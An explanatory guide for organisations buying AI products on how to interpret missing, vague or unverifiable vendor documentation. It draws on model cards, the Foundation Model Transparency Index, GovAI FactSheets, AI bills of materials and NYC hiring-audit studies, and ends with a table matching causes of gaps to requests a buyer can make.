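# Missing or Unverifiable Documentation from AI Vendors: What a Buyer Should Infer and Do

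## What AI vendors document, and how the record can fall short

AI documentation is a company's written account of what an AI system is for, what data it was trained on, how it did in tests and where it tends to fail. Buyers depend on it because they often cannot try the product properly before paying. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study covering seven US local governments, found that staff had to sign a contract before they could use AI systems behind a vendor's paywall. Until then they had the vendor's proposal, a sales demonstration and any paperwork they had requested. Several regretted their contract terms once harms showed up in use.

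AI vendors' documentation is often thin, and some of it consists of claims that nobody outside the company can check. The buyer must judge what this implies about the product, and decide whether to press for more, run its own tests, restrict the use or reject the product.

### Who writes for whom

Most purchases involve three parties. The *upstream developer* trains the underlying model. The *vendor* sells a product that runs on it. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, called the *buyer* while it is still choosing or negotiating. One company can hold two of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot directly to a hospital.

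The EU's AI Act defines these roles a little differently. Under its definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, whether paid or free. An upstream developer can therefore be the provider of the model while a vendor is the provider of the finished system. A buyer who asks "the provider" for training data should specify which one it means.

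When one company builds a model and another sells a product based on it, each can document only what it has seen. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with vendors and public officials, reports that many vendors selling to US governments integrate or fine-tune (train further) someone else's model. Those vendors often have no access to the original model's training data or internals.

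### The documents

The best-known format is the *model card*. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record to accompany a trained model. Their template has nine sections, including intended and out-of-scope uses, metrics, test data, training data and caveats. They wanted results reported for separate groups of people and for combinations, such as age and sex together, because researchers had already found that commercial face recognition failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women. The template's entry for training data begins "May not be possible to provide in practice", and sets a minimum for that case, such as how the data divide among the relevant groups. A card that omits training data altogether doesn't meet even that minimum.

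For leading models, the model card has grown into a long document, usually called a *system card*, much of it about risks and safety tests. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, credit system cards with exposing social and ethical risks but criticize them as mostly qualitative and costly to maintain. They compared five documentation formats and rated none better than medium for comparing one project with another. A system card also describes only the upstream model, so a vendor that forwards it in reply to a question about a product built on that model has documented one component, not the whole product.

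The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet* comes closer to what a buyer needs, because it concerns the product and the buyer sets the questions. The coalition, a group of US state and local governments that formed in 2023 and now has over 600 public-sector members, wrote 23 questions for agencies to put to vendors, who answer in free text. The questions cover the system's training data, test data and current scores, and include "What conditions does the model perform poorly under?" According to Kuehnert and colleagues, the coalition's own review looks mainly at whether the form is complete, and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are accurate.

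Some laws require a *training data summary*, which is a public description of the data used to train a model. The company that trained the model normally publishes it, so it probably does not cover data that the vendor added afterwards.

An *AI bill of materials* lists the ingredients of an AI system. It is modeled on the "software bill of materials" (SBOM), which lists every component in a program so that users can see whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The AI version is called an "AIBOM" or "SBOM for AI", names that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) treats as equivalent. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum elements for AIBOMs. They include the model's known limitations, its lineage (for instance, which earlier model it was fine-tuned from), and where each dataset came from and how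 its creators collected it. The performance elements cover security benchmarks and operating figures such as uptime and response time, but no element covers accuracy on the buyer's task, so a deployer could have a complete bill of materials without knowing how often the system is wrong.

Finally, the *test report* has no standard form. The FactSheet includes questions on whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias and accuracy, and whether the agency may read the study, including its "methodology and results". Kuehnert and colleagues graded vendors' answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. For full marks, a vendor had to explain how it tested the system, what it found, who ran the tests, and when and how it repeats them. A buyer could reasonably copy these requirements into its own request.

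### What a buyer decides with them

Three items carry most of the weight.

Information about *training data* lets a buyer judge whether the system has learned from people and documents like those the buyer deals with, and so whether to expect errors or bias on the buyer's cases. It also bears on legal exposure, so the FactSheet asks whether the vendor obtained all the data legally and holds licences for its use. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) tells buyers to get a clear statement on whether the vendor will train on the deployer's data.

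*Test results* help a buyer decide whether the system is good enough for the job, which of several products does it best, and how much human checking the output will need. The test has to resemble the buyer's intended use, hence the Australian question "How has the system been tested for this type of use?" If the system judges people, the buyer needs results for each group as well as an average. A tool that is right in 95% of cases for a group that makes up four-fifths of the total, and in 70% of the remaining cases, is still 90% accurate overall.

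Deployers can use a list of *limitations* to decide where not to use a system and what safeguards to add. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* describes a vendor of autonomous drone technology that was open about the conditions in which its system performed poorly. The city rewrote its usage policy to keep the drones out of those conditions.

### Five situations behind a gap

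A *documentation gap* is information a buyer needs that is missing, refused, too vague to use, or unknown even to the vendor. An *unverifiable claim* is a vendor's statement that the buyer cannot check. Together these cover five situations, and a buyer who treats them all alike will be too harsh on some vendors and too lenient on others.

**The item is not public, but the vendor will supply it on request.** A typical case would be a bias study that a vendor does not publish but emails to any customer who asks. Vendors in the city interviews often left out basic facts until somebody asked. In one chatbot purchase, the city's team never considered that the chatbot might give false answers and did not discuss this with the vendor. Until the buyer has asked, the gap reflects the buyer's process as much as the vendor's conduct.

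**The buyer asked and the vendor refused.** One vendor told a city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy classed that as an unacceptable answer, and the director dropped the purchase. Vendors also refused to give other cities accuracy figures by demographic group, or to say whether they would train their models on city data. A refusal does not prove that the figure is bad, since vendors also have commercial reasons for secrecy. But it does show that someone at the company read the question and chose not to answer it, whereas information missing from a website may not have been left out deliberately.

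**Some vendors answer too vaguely for the answer to be useful.** One FactSheet, for a system that detects objects in city streets, describes the training data as "collected with proprietary methods". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined 500 model cards and found safety sections that warn a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or any failure that the developer saw. Such answers are easy to miss because the field isn't blank. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* addresses this by having reviewers tick one box for whether the vendor provided each item and another for whether it is adequate for the state's use.

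Sometimes documentation is missing because the vendor does not have the information. A company that builds on GPT-4 through OpenAI's programming interface cannot list the data used to train GPT-4. Chae and colleagues note that developers often train models partly on the output of other models and rarely disclose this in any standard way, so a firm building on such a model cannot tell where its safety behaviour came from. Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies abroad, whoever lists a product's software components should state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. The guidance covers software in general, but a buyer can ask for the same distinction in an AI questionnaire. A vendor that honestly does not know is not concealing anything, but the buyer still faces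 the same risk.

**Some vendors make specific claims that the buyer cannot check.** One FactSheet reports "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". This is more specific than the vague answers, but to interpret it a buyer would need at least the test data and the exact measure, and the vendor gave neither. Another vendor was clearer. It used "precision" to mean answers that are correct and address the question, and it reported 79.5% against a target of 90%. But it did not describe how it ran the test, so a reader of its FactSheet cannot tell whether the figure is accurate.

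### An invented case

The following case is invented, though the vendor's claim is close to the real one above. An employer wants to buy a tool that ranks job applicants. The vendor built it on another company's language model. Its brochure promises "90% accuracy based on internal testing", says nothing about training data and lists no limitations. The employer has not yet asked for anything more. If it keeps a record along the lines of the Virginia form, with a column added for the reason, the first entries look like this:

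| Item | What the vendor supplied | Adequate? | Why the rest is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing | No | Not known: the employer has not asked |
| Test results | "90% accuracy based on internal testing" | No | Not known: no test data, measure or results by group |
| Limitations | Nothing | No | Not known: the employer has not asked |

So far, the employer can classify only the accuracy figure, which is an unverifiable claim. The tool ranks applicants, and it is not obvious what would make a ranking 90% accurate. Perhaps the vendor counted how often the tool agreed with recruiters about whom to shortlist. If recruiters shortlist 100 of every 1,000 applicants, a tool that rejected everybody would agree with them about the other 900, and its vendor could advertise the same 90%.

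The blank on training data leaves two questions open. The vendor may not know what data the language model was trained on, but it should know whether it fine-tuned that model on old CVs and hiring decisions, and whose they were. The employer should ask the two questions separately, so that a truthful "we don't know" to the first isn't taken as an answer to the second.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse for leaving out the tool's limitations. By the vendor's own figure, the tool got one case in ten wrong, so if the internal test took place, the company had errors it could have examined.

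## How much documentation AI developers publish

The employer in the invented case has three inadequate entries in its record and doesn't know whether any of them is unusual. It can infer little about this vendor from a blank on training data if hardly any developer describes its training data, but missing test results need explaining if nearly every developer publishes theirs. Several research groups have counted what developers publish, item by item, and a buyer can compare a vendor's record with their counts.

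### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed count, and it covers upstream developers. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the developer tested it; and 36 cover what happens after release, from usage rules to incident reports. A company's score, out of 100, is the number of indicators on which it has told the public enough. If another firm holds the information, the company can usually still earn the point by saying so and naming that firm.

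The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers wrote reports from public sources for six others (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) because they thought these companies were too important to leave out. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined and have no score. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then contest its scores or supply more information. This raised the average score by almost ten points, which suggests that companies will release a fair amount when asked specific questions.

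The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. The average overstates how well a typical company did, because the top three scores pull it up. The median score was OpenAI's 35, and ten of the thirteen companies scored below 50.

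Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, since firms in the same industry scored anywhere from 14 to 95. IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, so companies clearly can publish this information. But IBM's Granite is small by current standards, and IBM put the total cost of the 8-billion-parameter version at about $10 million. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about the models that probably took the most computing power to train. A company with a far more expensive model may feel it has more to lose by publishing, and IBM's score doesn't show whether it would.

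The type of customer seems to matter too. The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on the model's risks when they build on it. The first group is small, and Amazon scored an unremarkable 39. Still, the three top scorers all sell to enterprises, although one firm that refused to take part argued that this kind of transparency doesn't suit such companies.

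The scores describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Developers have since replaced these models, so a buyer should treat the Index as evidence of companies' disclosure habits and look up the documents for the current model. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, still lists the December 2025 edition as current.

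### What leading developers usually leave out

Training data is the largest gap in what developers publish. On the five indicators that cover basic properties of the data (its size, languages and subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could recreate it), companies earned 15% of the available points, and eight of the thirteen earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals between AI developers and publishers. It is therefore normal for a buyer to get no information about training data from one of these developers.

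Test results are more common. Twelve of the thirteen companies, all except Midjourney, published results from tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also released the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions.

That overlap matters because a model can do well on questions it has already seen. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them also appeared in the training data with their answers. If the model has memorised those 200 and gets 60% of the other 800 right, it scores 680, which the developer reports as 68%. A buyer whose questions are all new should expect 60%, but can't correct the reported score without knowing the overlap.

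Developers publish less about a model's risks than about its abilities. Nine listed the risks they had considered, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Eight listed safeguards they had added, and three of those eight (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well the safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results on ability help sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue the developer.

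All thirteen companies published terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and a statement of permitted and prohibited uses. These documents tell customers what they may do and help the developer if a dispute reaches court.

Open refusals are also routine now. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence about proprietary information. Google acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 30 indicators, and Amazon for 33. A refusal is still more telling than a blank, as the previous section said, but "proprietary" is the standard answer when a buyer asks a leading developer about its computing power or data sources. It is not the standard answer to a question about accuracy on the buyer's own task, since nearly all of these companies publish some accuracy figures.

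### Whether developers publish less than they used to

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), takes its title from the 2025 drop but also mentions that the criteria changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are reworked and only 9 are unchanged. The criteria also became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for.

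Four companies also joined the Index in 2025, and all of them ranked in the bottom half. Going by published scores, the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions lost five or six points on average, about a third of the headline fall of 17. Some of that loss will come from the stricter questions. For Mistral and Anthropic, some may also come from the change in method, because both wrote their own reports in 2024 and the researchers wrote them in 2025. The 2024 figure is also an imperfect baseline, because much of that year's rise came from companies publishing information for the first time in their reports to the Index.

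Some developers did become less transparent, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process) but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Over the same period, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72. The Index is therefore good evidence that particular companies, especially Meta, now disclose less than they did, but rather weak evidence of a collapse across the industry.

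The trend is less useful to a buyer than the item counts, but it means a vendor's old documentation may be fuller than its new documentation. A buyer should therefore check that any model card it relies on is for the version on offer.

*Silent Updates*, an August 2026 scorecard, rates how well nine developers disclose the changes they make to models after release. They averaged 44% of the available points, from 22% for Meta to 62% for OpenAI. Every company in the Index had earned its point for publishing a change log, so a company can apparently publish one and still leave customers unable to tell much about what changed. The scorecard also rates seven hosts, which are companies that run other developers' models for paying customers. Most did fairly well, but they often failed to say whether they had compressed a model to run it more cheaply (called quantization) or when the original developer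 had changed it. A buyer who uses a model through a host should ask the host about both.

### Open-weight models

Five of the thirteen companies in the Index had released their flagship model with open weights, which means that anybody can download the model's numerical parameters and run it. These five were more forthcoming on average, scoring 50 compared with 35 for the eight closed developers. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81, account for the whole difference. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more widely used, average 30, which is below the closed group.

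A developer can publish a model's weights without documenting how the model was made. The weights are valuable because they let a buyer run its own tests on its own machines, but the buyer cannot reconstruct the list of training documents from them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the definition of open source, asks for. Outside that group, it describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rates 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the EU AI Act's documentation rules. The Swiss model Apertus 70B came first with 38 points out of 42, compared with an average of 27.

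Most open models come from much smaller organisations than these, and developers usually share them through Hugging Face, a website that hosts millions of models. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models there had a card, 85% had an explicit licence, and 21% had an acceptable-use policy. Cards are often short. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, examined the 1,000 models ranked highest by likes and downloads. They found 926 with a card in English, but only 231 of those had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code.

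Chae and colleagues found no relationship between a model's popularity and its documentation. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a model card covered governance topics. The developer's identity was a much better guide. Meta's and Google's cards contained more safety terms, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer.

For *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang read 100 Hugging Face model cards and recorded whether each card gave details on a topic, only mentioned it or left it out. Their survey follows a 2024 analysis of 32,000 cards by Liang and colleagues, the first large study that many later ones cite. More than 90% of the 100 cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% included something on safety evaluation, and about 60% included something on bias or unsuitable uses. Only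 about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how to work out why the model gives the answers it does. Cards often mentioned safety, bias and limitations without giving any detail.

The largest study gives much lower figures. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, started from almost three million models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 that people had downloaded more than 100 times. They ran each through a free tool from OWASP, a software security organisation, that reads a model's page and fills in an AI bill of materials automatically. Then they counted the fields:

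| Field in the generated bill of materials | Share of 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Among models that both named their datasets and linked to a paper, 49% also had a limitations entry, compared with 7% of models that did neither. A buyer can quickly check for both items, but their presence doesn't prove that the documentation is good.

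### Fields that only look empty

The zero for intended use in the last row is suspicious. The model card format has included this field since Mitchell and colleagues proposed it, and it is hard to believe that none of the 97,940 developers mentioned intended use. Six other model-card fields, including metrics, ethical considerations and training information, were also exactly zero. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics on more than 90% of a smaller set of cards from the same website.

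More likely, the software didn't recognise information that was there. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction limits may affect which fields appear. Developers use different headings for the same kind of information, so a program that looks only for "Intended use" will miss a paragraph under "What you can do with this model". In the documents that Mamirov and colleagues collected, information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38.

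The tool can also overstate how much documentation exists. It detected a description for practically every model, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions held more than placeholder text. It also gives full marks for "required fields" such as the serial number and format version of the bill of materials itself, which have nothing to do with how well the model is documented. Partly for this reason, no model scored below 46.6 out of 100. The average was 54 and the highest score was 68.7, so a vendor's score of 55 from this tool is ordinary.

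Estimates of how many model cards include safety information depend heavily on the method used. Chae and colleagues found it on 75% of cards, Mamirov and colleagues on about 65%, and Erfan and colleagues on 10%. The samples differ, since Chae and colleagues looked only at the most popular models, but so do the counting rules. Chae and colleagues counted a card if it contained any word from a list of safety terms, whereas Erfan and colleagues counted it only if their software filled a dedicated field. Buyers should assume that well under 75% of open models come with a usable safety test, and shouldn't put much weight on any of the three figures.

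People also miss information. For the six companies whose Index reports the researchers wrote themselves, they also had an AI agent search the same sources. The agent found information that the human experts had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the experts found information that the agent had missed on 8. The experts spent weeks on the task, so a procurement officer who finds nothing after an hour on a vendor's website should write "not found" and then ask the vendor.

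### AI agents

Everything so far concerns models, but most buyers buy products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited one type of product, AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks with several steps under limited supervision. Of the 30 agents it documented, 13 are tools for automating business processes, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, 12 are chat assistants with access to tools, and 5 operate a web browser or a computer. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using only public information, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

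No public information was found for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields. Companies normally describe what their agents can do and what they cost, but more often than not they publish nothing on a given safety question.

Only four of the 30 agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Nearly all run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the vendor can often point to the upstream developer's system card. That card doesn't cover what happens when the vendor gives the model a customer's email account and permission to send messages. Buyers should therefore expect the relevant safety test to be missing.

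Staufer and colleagues used "none found" when they had found no public information and "none" when they had confirmed that the thing doesn't exist. The employer in the invented case could use both labels in its own record.

These 30 are prominent products, since a company had to be large, well known or widely searched for to qualify. The small firm that sells the employer its hiring tool is unlike Microsoft or the 13 developers in the Transparency Index. Counts of what such vendors disclose come mainly from their answers to public buyers, which the next section covers.

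### Complete documentation of poor testing

All of these audits measure completeness, meaning whether a developer has said something on a topic and how specific it was. They don't measure the quality of the testing. The Index gives a company a point for publishing its capability tests, whether the tests were demanding or trivial. IBM's risk disclosure is exemplary. It names the test and gives seven separate scores for harms such as deception and leaks of personal information, all between 0.81 and 0.87 on a scale where higher is better. A buyer still has to decide whether that test resembles their own use and whether 0.81 is good enough. A company with a low score in these audits may test its models thoroughly and keep the results to itself.

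Scores also differ between audits. xAI got 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index and about 80% from Mamirov and colleagues, published in the same month. The Index scored Grok 3, and by November 2025 xAI had published a card for the newer Grok 4.1, but the larger cause of the gap is probably the choice of questions. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their marks for safety evaluation and severe risks such as help with cyberattacks, the subjects xAI's card concentrates on. In the Index, 20 of the 100 points concern training data and 9 concern computing power, and xAI discloses almost nothing about either. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models do the marking by majority vote, for under $3 in total across 50 models. When a vendor quotes a transparency score, the buyer should ask which audit it comes from and then look up the items that matter to the purchase.

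Specificity can mislead in the same way. If the employer's vendor copied the claim "90% accuracy based on internal testing" from its brochure into a model card, a program that checks for evaluation metrics could well mark the field as present, even though the employer would have learned nothing new.

The Index's counts show the same weakness across the industry. Developers most often publish rules for customers and headline results, and least often publish the information an outsider would need to judge those results. The employer's blank on training data is therefore ordinary, but it would be unusual for a leading developer to have no usable test results at all.

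| Item | Developers that publish it, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 |
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| List of risks considered | 9 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Evidence that safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating capability tests | 2 |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
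| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

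## Finding out why something is missing

The firm selling the hiring tool is much smaller than Google or IBM, so the employer needs to know what companies of that size write when a customer questions them. The best evidence is a study by Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University. They analysed 39 AI FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025, and interviewed 19 people who fill in or read these forms, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. None of the nine vendors had more than 200 staff, and one had only one person.

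### What vendors wrote on 39 forms

Two researchers scored each form separately and then settled their disagreements. They gave 1 point for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for specifics.

Vendors did best at explaining their products' intended use and its limits, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and seven full marks. In a typical middle-scoring answer, the vendor of a tool that reviews permit applications said it had trained the tool on old project files from municipal permitting departments, but didn't say which municipalities. One vendor with full marks, which makes a writing assistant, explained that it trains on a random, anonymised sample of text from its free accounts.

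Test results were worse, with no performance results on 21 of the 39 forms. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a metric, such as accuracy, without giving a number. (Elsewhere Kuehnert and colleagues put the number of forms with the lowest score for evaluation at 22.) No vendor earned full marks for its performance metrics. Those that reported scores had used private test data, so a buyer could not compare their scores. Some vendors described business value, and one reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer may well want that figure, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

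These numbers could overstate or understate how willing vendors in general are to answer. Firms that join a coalition for responsible AI are probably more willing than most. But the coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry, and a vendor may tell a customer things in private that it would not post there. A buyer should check the registry before writing to a vendor, in case the vendor has already answered the same question for a city.

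### The reasons vendors give

In the interviews, vendors said they were worried about competitors. They saw their prompts, internal rules of thumb and fine-tuning methods as their main assets, and one said, "that's our edge". US public records law adds to the worry, because anyone can request a government body's documents. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Others could not answer because the information belonged to the upstream developer. Several suggested that the coalition add a checklist of common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

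These reasons explain some gaps better than others. A vendor that wanted to protect its methods would probably describe its test loosely and publish the score. The 18 vendors instead named the measure and left out the score. An accuracy score gives a competitor little to copy, and a vendor can measure its own product's accuracy without knowing what GPT was trained on.

No vendor in the study gave poor results as a reason, which is unsurprising in an interview with researchers. On the buyers' side, city employees in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* said that companies are unwilling to report unfavourable results. Kuehnert and colleagues say that they cannot infer a vendor's intentions from what it wrote on a form.

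### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works poorly as an evaluation but better as a way to start a conversation. Vendors tended to treat it as advertising, while agencies wanted evidence that a system was safe and suitable, and a public form that vendors fill in voluntarily can't serve both purposes well. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on the forms alone, and suggest that agencies add independent audits, pilots or tests. One of them, Ravit Dotan, advises agencies in TechBetter's *New research* to ask whether a form has enough information to start a conversation, and not to expect every detail at once, because that can overwhelm a small business and put its intellectual property at risk.

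Even a poor answer can show the agency what to ask next. One vendor, asked about the conditions in which its product does badly, wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". The agency can describe its use case and ask again. Another vendor said it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process". The agency can ask what the reviewers check and how often they overrule the system. The tone of the questions also matters. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave frank, imperfect answers because it knew that the questions were not a "gotcha".

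This is good advice when the vendor is willing to talk. But in the city interviews, which some of the same researchers conducted, many vendors refused direct questions, and many of those purchases went ahead because the staff who reviewed the AI had no power to stop them. So the buyer needs a deadline for answers and a reviewer who can reject the product. It should also ask before signing, because vendors already under contract refused to let some cities switch off new AI features and refused others access to data collected on their own residents.

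### Six causes and their signs

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for these audits at 391 employers, for up to half an hour each. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, the students found 14 audit reports. *Null Compliance* lists seven possible causes for a missing report. For example, the employer may not use such a tool, or it may have commissioned an audit and decided not to post it. The researchers had no power to investigate, so they did not call any of the missing reports a violation.

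A buyer can ask the vendor why a document is missing and withhold payment until it gets an answer. Asking helped the researchers even though they had no such leverage. Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent an audit that the students had missed.

Six causes probably account for most gaps in a vendor's documentation, and each tends to leave signs. For most of these causes, the buyer can also make a request that an innocent vendor could easily accept.

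*Neglect* is the easiest explanation to rule out. On the FactSheets it appeared as blank fields, broken links and notes that a policy was still "in progress". A careless vendor also tends to leave out things that would flatter it, so gaps scattered across unrelated questions suggest neglect more than a single gap on an awkward question does. The buyer can resend the unanswered question on its own to a named person, with a deadline. If the vendor ignores it again, neglect is a much less likely explanation.

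*Ignorance of the upstream model* is likely when a vendor describes its own work in detail but says little about the model underneath. The form from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics has a table for outside models, with columns for name, provider, version, training data cutoff and type of licence. A vendor should know at least the name and version of a model it pays for or has downloaded, and the buyer can use these to look up the upstream developer's documents. If the vendor won't name the model, it is withholding something it knows.

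*Trade secrecy* is a plausible explanation when a vendor describes its results but withholds its methods. The word "proprietary" is weak evidence of it, because vendors in the city interviews made intellectual property claims to avoid completing a FactSheet. The buyer can offer to read the document under a confidentiality agreement or to accept a copy with the sensitive parts blacked out. A public agency may be unable to promise confidentiality, because public records law can require it to release documents it holds. After checking with its lawyers, it could ask to read the document on the vendor's screen without taking a copy. A vendor that refuses all of these offers probably has concerns beyond protecting its methods from competitors.

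Sometimes *nobody has done the test*. The typical sign is that the vendor names a measure without giving a number, or offers praise instead of a result. One vendor, asked about performance, answered that its chatbot shows "high accuracy", based on internal tests and customer feedback. Another sold a city a gunshot detector but supplied no evaluations of it and no advice on how to do one, so the staff had to invent their own measures. The right request is for a signed yes-or-no statement on whether the company has measured a particular thing on the version it is selling. A "no" is useful, and from a young company it may be innocent. But *Null Compliance* describes deliberate ignorance, where a firm avoids research because the findings could expose it to legal risk. That is more plausible for an established vendor whose customers have been asking about bias for years.

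*Fear of lawsuits* can lead a vendor to keep even good results private. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that the AI hiring tools of Workday, a large seller of personnel software, discriminated against them. On May 29, 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. A vendor may therefore have tested carefully and still have a lawful reason to withhold the results.

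A reply that comes from the legal department or mentions privilege suggests this cause. Pressing for the old report will probably fail, so the buyer should propose a new test that both parties run on the buyer's own records. The buyer may well have the right to use those records. According to the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026), each customer owns its own content under Workday's standard contract, so the court also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. An employer should get legal advice before running such a test, because the result will also be evidence about its own hiring.

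The remaining explanation is *poor results*, which no request can expose directly. The New York audits give an idea of how poor results look from outside. Auditors there report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women are selected, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat anything below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is only a rule of thumb.

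Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in published audits, and nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though Wright and colleagues could not establish why. Employers seem to publish good audits and withhold bad ones, although the evidence is indirect. Fear of lawsuits would also explain some of this pattern, since a ratio above 0.8 does not rule out a claim.

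The sign of poor results is selective disclosure, such as reporting an average without the breakdown by group, or publishing one year's test and not the next. The buyer should ask the vendor for a list of every test it ran on the current version, including those it doesn't want to share, and for the number of people each test left out. Gerchick and colleagues found that hiring tools that seem to pass the 0.8 test could often fail it, depending on how applicants with no recorded race or sex had fared.

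| Cause of the gap | Sign | Request that tests the innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Blanks and dead links on unrelated questions | The same question again, to a named person, with a date |
| Ignorance of the upstream model | Good answers about the product, none about the model under it | Name, provider and version of the model |
| Trade secrecy | Results given, methods withheld | Review under a confidentiality agreement, or a redacted copy |
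| No testing done | A measure without a number; praise or time saved in place of accuracy | Signed yes-or-no statement that a test took place, with its date |
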